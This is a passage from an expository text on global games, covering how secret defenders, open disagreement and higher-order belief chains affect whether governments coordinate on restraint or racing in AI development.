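Morris and Yang's result covers many kinds of evidence besides signals that equal the true value plus a random error. As evidence becomes easier to obtain, the outcome is again the one that Laplacian beliefs give.

For AI, whether the single outcome survives may depend largely on the kind of test. Estimates of a model's overall danger are imprecise near any threshold. But whether a model can break into a particular test network may have a definite answer, and two governments that ran the test separately might both get it. If they had agreed to restrain once a model passed, they could restrain at a danger level well below 1/2. They could also agree on a test that models pass only when the danger is far higher.

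### An opponent who acts in secret

*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) finds that a currency crisis can have several outcomes even when no one has public evidence. It adds a large investor who wants the currency to keep its fixed rate. The investor has a private signal and can pay to defend the currency while the traders are deciding whether to attack, so the traders choose without seeing the defence.

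In their main example, the investor can mount a defence that offsets selling by 80 per cent of traders. The defence costs 0.71, and the investor gains 1 if the fixed rate survives, so the investor defends only when at least 71 per cent sure that doing so will decide whether the rate survives. A defence would fail if the currency were very weak and would be unnecessary if it were strong, so the investor defends only at signals in between.

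Each trader needs a 91.9 per cent chance of success to attack. What a trader exactly at the threshold can expect depends on how strong a currency the traders would bring down if nobody defended it:

| Strongest currency that would fall without a defence | Chance of success without a defence | Chance lost to the defence | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 99.6% | 7.7 points | 91.9% |
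| 0.020 | 98.0% | 8.2 points | 89.8% |
| 0.044 | 95.6% | 3.7 points | 91.9% |
| 0.081 | 91.9% | 0 | 91.9% |

The trader is indifferent in every row except the one for 0.020, so the other three rows are equilibria. Without the investor, the only equilibrium would be the one at 0.081. If traders expect a strong defence, they attack only very weak currencies, which gives the investor good reason to defend. If they attack somewhat stronger ones, the investor defends at fewer signals, and eventually a defence is no longer worth its cost.

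Lukyanov and Yosifov used computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove that the example has exactly three symmetric threshold equilibria. They chose the numbers to produce the effect and don't suggest it is common. The typical errors are large, about 0.35 for traders and 0.22 for the investor, so the example doesn't show what happens as the errors vanish. If the defence cost more than about 0.93, the investor would never use it, and there would again be one outcome.

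Other models with a powerful player keep the single outcome even though that player acts in secret, so secrecy alone doesn't bring back several outcomes. Lukyanov and Yosifov point to a model by Corsetti and others in which a large trader secretly joins the attack. In a model by Jann and Schottmüller, a defender secretly chooses how much to spend, and there is one equilibrium if there are enough potential attackers.

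A coalition for restraint could face a similar opponent. A large company or a state outside the coalition might secretly offer chips or money to governments that kept racing, but only when it thought the offer could change the outcome. Potential members would then have to guess how much secret resistance to expect, and more than one guess could be right.

### Open disagreement

Governments may also start from different views of AI and know that they do. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, studies a large group in which everyone knows how widely the members' initial expectations differ. If each member's initial uncertainty is s, its private error is σ and the spread of expectations across the group is d, there is a single threshold for every set of payoffs and average expectations when

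√((s²/σ)² + d²) ≥ 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

With s and σ both at 0.2 and no disagreement, the left side is 0.2, so several outcomes are possible. If initial expectations typically differ by 0.35, the left side rises to just over 0.40 and only one outcome remains. Wide disagreement leaves fewer moderates, the members whose choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

This might describe a large coalition in which some governments have long feared AI and others have long dismissed the danger. It is less informative about two rivals, because it relies on a large group with few members in the middle. The single outcome can also be a bad one, since a group made up mostly of governments that dismiss the danger could be certain to race.

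### Can small doubts lead anywhere?

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised a more general objection in 2007 about rationalizable choices, which are those that survive iterated elimination. Both restraint and racing are rationalizable if θ is common knowledge and equals 0.4. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that for any rationalizable choice, some small change in beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. "Small" means that the new beliefs closely match the old ones through as many levels of "A knows that B knows" as we like, and may diverge only at higher levels.

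A chain of imaginary governments shows how this works. The first is convinced that θ is 1.2, so it restrains whatever its rival does. The second knows that θ is 0.4 but thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to be the first government. It needs to be only 60 per cent confident that its rival will restrain, so it restrains too. The third knows that θ is 0.4 and is sure that its rival is the second government, so it also restrains, and we can continue the chain as far as we like. A government a hundred steps along knows that θ is 0.4, knows that its rival knows, and so on for about a hundred levels, yet restraint is still its only reasonable choice.

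If the chain starts with a government convinced that θ is −0.2, every later government races. The governments a hundred steps along the two chains have the same beliefs up to about the hundredth level, but one has to restrain and the other has to race. An intelligence service could not tell them apart by asking what they think about the danger, or what they think their rival thinks.

Not every kind of small doubt therefore selects the risk-dominant outcome. Carlsson and van Damme's noise does so because each government sees an even chance that its own reading is the higher one. The chains that start from 1.2 and −0.2 contain no such even chances.

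Defenders of global games accept this but argue that their kind of doubt is natural, because it arises when people measure the same thing separately with similar instruments. The chain that leads to restraint at 0.4 instead needs each government to have a lopsided belief about the next. Morris and Yildiz defend the original models this way, but they also list two common criticisms. The first is that accurate public evidence can destroy the even chance. The second is that if the even chance always held, people would change their behaviour every time conditions crossed the threshold, which doesn't seem to happen. Their own model needs the even chance only after a large shock, and people otherwise follow habit.

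Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem is an equal problem for the prediction that two governments will coordinate on restraint because it is better for both. At θ = 0.4, a small doubt of the right kind would make racing the only reasonable choice.

Angeletos and colleagues think global games are best at showing how people's beliefs about one another affect what they do, and that arguing over whether there is one outcome or several can distract from this. When two governments have alarming test results, it is most useful to find out how each thinks its results compare with the other's.
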